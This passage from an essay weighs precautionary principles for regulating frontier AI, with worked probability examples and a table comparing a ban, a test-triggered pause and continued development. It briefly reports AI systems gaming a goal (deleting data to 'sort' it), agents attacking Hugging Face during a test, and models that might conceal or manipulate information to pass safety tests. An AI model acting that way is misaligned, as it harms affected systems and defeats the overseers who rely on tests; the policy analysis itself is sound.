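His later writing on AI deals with smaller matters. In the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence*, Sunstein (2025) argues that AI "choice engines" could help consumers who lack information or make predictable mistakes. In *AI Regulation and the China Question*, Sunstein (2026) rejects the idea that the United States should not regulate AI until China does. He points out that nobody would have said that about the Clean Air Act, because American pollution harms Americans whatever China does. He supports an AI regulatory commission that would build on existing law, as the Federal Trade Commission does, if it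 protects against serious domestic risks without stifling desirable innovation or endangering American interests.

That essay doesn't mention extinction or his catastrophe principle. Matt Reardon, a reader, commented that the current debate is mostly about rules strong enough to make people feel secure against existential risk, and that such rules would restrict the work that might decide a winner-take-all race. He has found a gap in the argument, because American rules can reduce the harm that American companies do but can't protect Americans from a catastrophe that begins in a Chinese laboratory.

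### Whether the probabilities are unknown

Rawls and Gardiner accept maximin only if the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about the gains she gives up, and would otherwise risk an outcome she could hardly accept. AI nearly meets the first condition. According to New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity, while Dario Amodei puts the chance of a civilizational catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent.

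The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) cites three reports as reassurance because they show no expert consensus behind predictions of extinction. But this lack of consensus doesn't mean experts agree that extinction is unlikely. Their disagreement is a reason to think its probability is unknown, which is a condition for using maximin.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson thinks maximin favours regulating AI now, because AI carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate a great deal of existing law, and that governments already regulate pandemics and greenhouse gases without knowing the exact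 odds.

Tokson also argues that experts can estimate the risk by dividing it into parts that have precedents:

- Computers already outperform people at chess and many other tasks, which bears on whether AI will surpass people in general.
- AI systems have already pursued the wrong goal. One learned that the fastest way to sort data was to delete it.
- Humans and invasive animals have driven other species extinct, which bears on what a more capable rival might do to us.

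An expert would then multiply the estimates. If she gave the three parts chances of 50, 40 and 25 percent, the combined chance would be 5 percent. But if each estimate could be half or double the true figure, the true combined chance could be anywhere from 0.6 to 40 percent.

This creates a problem for Tokson. If the multiplication produces a reliable number, a regulator can use expected value and doesn't need maximin. If it produces only a wide range, she faces bounded uncertainty, and a break-even analysis may be enough. Tokson also accepts that regulation would be unjustified if AI's uncertain benefits probably outweighed its uncertain harms, which is a cost-benefit test. His argument is a good answer to people who want exact odds before acting, but it doesn't show that regulators should ignore the available odds.

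Tokson also says that a majority of AI experts give at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something equivalent. That was doubtful when he wrote it. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, Smith (2026) reads a chart from AI Impacts' 2023 survey as showing that only about a third of researchers gave a chance of 10 percent or more. The group's later survey, in which 51 percent did, supports Tokson's claim better.

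### Whether people care little about the gains

The hardest condition for AI to meet is that people care little about the gains they would give up. Smith can think of only two reasons to build something that might kill everyone: somebody else will build it anyway, or it might make people immortal. Someone who hopes for immortality could not say she cares little about what a ban would take away.

A short delay gives up much less than a century-long ban. Suppose AI would prevent 10 percent of the world's 60 million deaths a year. Delaying all of AI's benefits by 60 days would lead to about a million deaths that AI would have prevented, while a century-long ban would lead to 600 million. A million deaths is still a large loss, but for climate change Gardiner accepted costs that the world could manage. A short delay could meet that standard. A pause that begins only if a system fails a safety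 test could meet it more easily, because it delays nothing when the system passes.

However, the measures that give up little enough to satisfy this condition don't remove the worst case. After the 60 days, the company can train its next model, and that model could still kill everyone. Under maximin, the wait therefore achieves only a two-month delay. A permanent ban could remove the danger if everyone obeyed it, but it would give up the most. A pause until AI was certainly safe would also remove the danger, but nobody knows how long that would take, and the pause might never end.

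Rawls and Gardiner's conditions therefore give little support to the existing proposals for short delays. Someone could still defend a ban by adopting Aldred's reading of the relevant condition, under which no gain could make up for extinction. They would then have to show that a ban could not lead to an equally terrible outcome.

### Whether the precaution has an acceptable worst case

Extinction is plainly an outcome that people could hardly accept. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* that a world in which AI systems compete with people for resources, leaving human lives barely worth living, could be as bad as one without people.

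Slowing AI could also end in disaster if it left people without a defence against a pandemic or an asteroid. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* claims that AI is much more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, but its list of threats that AI might reduce can't establish that, because it doesn't weigh them against those AI might increase. Still, the mere possibility of an extinction that AI would have prevented is enough to defeat the maximin case for a ban.

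Gardiner would exclude unrealistic threats. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly recommends examining the actual pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind the numbers. Its two writers, longtime critics of environmental alarm, see little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted of their own volition, but they accept that software can do terrible damage without a will of its own. Their advice to examine pathways and assumptions is sensible, and a regulator who follows it will probably find attacks on computer networks more credible than a sudden robot uprising.

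### Judging one model or the whole series

Vredenburgh raises a different difficulty for precautionary rules that apply above some threshold of risk. She is replying to the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who describe four "survival stories" about how humanity might survive powerful AI: technical limits prevent the most dangerous systems, society bans them, the systems' goals turn out to be harmless, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. A precautionary principle might seem to support the ban.

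Vredenburgh, drawing on work by Johanna Thoma, replies that the answer depends on how many decisions the regulator considers together. Suppose the principle applies to any risk of extinction above 1 percent, and each of 200 new models adds a risk of 0.05 percent. Every model passes on its own, but the total risk is

1 − 0.9995^200 ≈ 9.5 percent

A regulator who judges each model separately would approve all of them, but one who judges the whole series would stop it. The principle doesn't specify which approach to use. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take the longer view, given how governments have handled climate change.

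This is a serious problem for any rule with a threshold. It matters less under expected value, because a regulator who weighs each model's small risk against its benefits will also have counted the total risk, provided she includes the way one system makes another more dangerous. Vredenburgh borrows a distinction from Atoosa Kasirzadeh between decisive risks, such as a deliberate nuclear attack, and accumulative risks, which weaken connected systems until a shock brings them down. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, banks gradually held less cash in reserve, and each could cover a shortage by borrowing from the others until suddenly they could no longer borrow.

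A regulator could deal with the threshold problem by setting one limit for all models combined, as a fishing authority sets a total catch. She would then have to decide how much of it each company may use.

### What a delay could teach

Under Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, governments can pay to keep open the option of preventing a harm while they learn more about it. Both sides of the AI debate use this argument. The International Center for Law & Economics, citing Posner and Sunstein, uses the value of information to argue that regulators should hold back, which it calls "strategic forbearance". Supporters of a slowdown use the argument to say that AI companies should hold back.

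The difference depends on which mistake is easier to undo. A government can repeal a rule, and the Center itself asks that AI rules expire after a set time unless renewed. An expiry date makes regulation easier to reverse, which weakens the case for forbearance. But nobody can bring back patients who died during a delay, so neither policy is fully reversible.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, modelled how quickly society should adopt a new technology. In their model, the technology improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be dangerous, and each sector of the economy can adopt it or wait. If disaster strikes, some of the sectors that have adopted it can't switch back, and the damage there continues. Each year without a disaster makes the technology look less likely to be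 dangerous, so society should adopt it gradually, starting where the damage would be smallest.

A standard formula shows how this kind of learning works. If people begin with a probability *μ* that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology causes disasters at a rate of *λ* a year, then after *t* years without one the probability is

μe^(−λt) / (μe^(−λt) + 1 − μ)

If *μ* is 10 percent and *λ* is 0.2, the probability falls to 3.9 percent after five years and 1.5 percent after ten. A government might allow AI tutors at once, let hospitals depend on AI after five years, and wait ten years before connecting it to the power grid.

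Acemoglu and Lensman also found that faster technical progress can be a reason for slower adoption. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, society has more to lose from a rapidly improving technology if it can't switch back. Companies adopt too quickly when they don't bear all the damage from a disaster, and a policy that treats all sectors alike generally doesn't correct this, because the danger differs between sectors.

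Their results depend on assumptions that may not hold for frontier AI. In the basic model, people learn about the risk as time passes, however few sectors use the technology. But if nobody builds the dangerous systems, people learn nothing about them from years without a disaster, so under a complete ban the probability of disaster would stay at 10 percent. The model also assumes that people survive the disaster and can switch some sectors back to the old technology, which rules out extinction. Finally, it assumes that the danger comes from use across the economy, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The model therefore supports slow adoption in hospitals and power grids better than it supports a halt to research.

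Bronwyn Howell, who studies regulation at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, argues that society learns about AI's risks mainly by using it. In *Regulating AI*, a 2024 interview with James Pethokoukis, she contrasts AI with medicines. Drug companies know roughly who might be harmed and what to test for, but nobody knows this about AI, so early limits may stop good uses and miss the real dangers. Her example is the law that made a man with a flag walk in front of every car. Legislators feared runaway horses, but a car was easier to control than a horse, and pedestrians learned to watch for the flag instead of the car. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024), Howell accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) recommends rules for particular uses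 over general ones.

Howell is persuasive about harms that people can survive and correct, but less so about catastrophe. She relies partly on laws that deal with harm after it happens, such as liability for negligence. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that liability, insurance and compensation funds all assume somebody can pay for the damage afterwards, which is impossible if the damage is existential. Howell also cites a count of only 123 harmful AI incidents in 2023, but a small number of minor accidents reveals little about the risk of a rare disaster. Vredenburgh gives the example of banks that seemed sound until their reserves fell too low. She recommends testing how well whole systems would withstand a shock, as central banks now do.

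Howell's point about unknown harms is a sound objection to lists of forbidden outcomes but not to slowing AI, because a regulator can give people more time to notice a harm without knowing in advance what it will be.

How much people can learn during a delay therefore depends on what they need to know. Researchers can study existing models, improve containment and practise detecting attacks without building anything stronger, but they can't directly observe how a stronger model behaves until somebody has built it. The Korea Times argues against panic on the grounds that recent incidents came mostly from flaws in oversight and engineering that companies can reduce with known security practices. The same claim also supports a short delay, since a company that knows how to fix its containment can do so before training the next model.

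Waiting for better evidence is worthwhile only if it will still be possible to stop later. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reports Geoffrey Hinton's warning that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. If he is right, the evidence may arrive too late for regulators to use. Financial commitments can also make stopping harder. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over ten years, about 80 percent of it impossible to cancel, which will make any pause more expensive for the company.

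### A ban, a triggered pause and continued development

Governments could ban the most capable systems, require a pause when a system fails a safety test, or let development continue with safeguards such as monitoring and outside audits. Suppose the next generation of AI has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous enough to cause extinction, and a test would flag 80 percent of dangerous systems and 10 percent of safe ones. A failed test leads to a three-year pause, which fixes any fault. Each year of delay does as much harm as adding 1.1 percentage points of extinction risk, the illustrative figure from the comparison of costs.

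- The test misses a fifth of the dangerous systems, so the remaining risk is 2 percent.
- The chance of a pause is 8 percent for a dangerous system plus 9 percent for a safe one, or 17 percent in all. Its expected cost is 0.17 × 3 × 1.1 ≈ 0.6 points.
- The remaining risk and the cost of delay add up to about 2.6 points, compared with 10 if nobody does anything.

If safeguards alone would cut the risk from 10 points to 5 at little cost, the triggered pause is better as long as the test catches more than about 55 percent of dangerous systems. Combining the two would be better still. A permanent ban would remove all 10 points, but its cost would exceed 10 points after about nine years.

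These conclusions depend on how likely the danger is. If the chance is 0.38 percent, false alarms make the triggered pause slightly worse than doing nothing. If it is 90 percent, a pause triggered by the same test leaves an 18 percent chance of extinction, and a long ban becomes much easier to defend.

The stronger versions of Sunstein's principle are less helpful. One version also counts people's reactions to a disaster, but extinction would leave nobody to react. It does strengthen the case for safeguards against smaller disasters, such as an attack on banks that starts a panic. Another version treats precaution as insurance, but with OMB's default setting, its formula implies that society should give up everything to avoid any chance of losing all its income. Officials could avoid this result by counting extinction twice as heavily instead. But delay also carries some risk of extinction,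 and the cost of a ban would exceed its benefit after about 13 years, rather than nine without the extra weight.

| Version of the principle | Permanent ban | Pause triggered by tests | Continued development with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Hard to justify unless the danger is very likely | Best at a 10% risk if the tests are good | Best if the tests are poor or the danger is remote |
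| Insurance | Somewhat easier to justify | Easier to justify, despite false alarms | Harder to justify alone |
| Maximin | Worst case may still be extinction | Worst case is extinction | Worst case is extinction |
| Irreversible harm | Keeps the option open but teaches little | Keeps the option open while people learn | Teaches most, but may lose the option without warning |

Maximin would favour the ban only if the ban made extinction impossible. Under a ban, extinction could still result from secret development or from a pandemic that AI could have stopped, so maximin gives no reason to prefer any of the three options.

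The triggered pause looks best under the versions that give guidance, but its tests may be much less than 80 percent accurate. Howell's objection applies here, because testers can look only for dangers they have thought of. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic's draft prospectus for investors warns that the company's models could "conceal or manipulate information", which might help a dangerous model pass the tests. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) say in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* that it remains uncertain how well legal and policy measures would work.

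A pause also requires someone to order it. Companies sometimes stop themselves, as OpenAI did when it withheld its latest model in autumn 2026 because of safety concerns. But the controls and audits that AI executives agreed to at the White House that September are voluntary, and a company that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing has a strong reason to doubt a failed test. Sunstein's proposed commission could make the decision if Congress gave it the power. His condition about innovation would require the commission to consider false alarms as well as missed dangers, so it would need to estimate how often its tests make each mistake.
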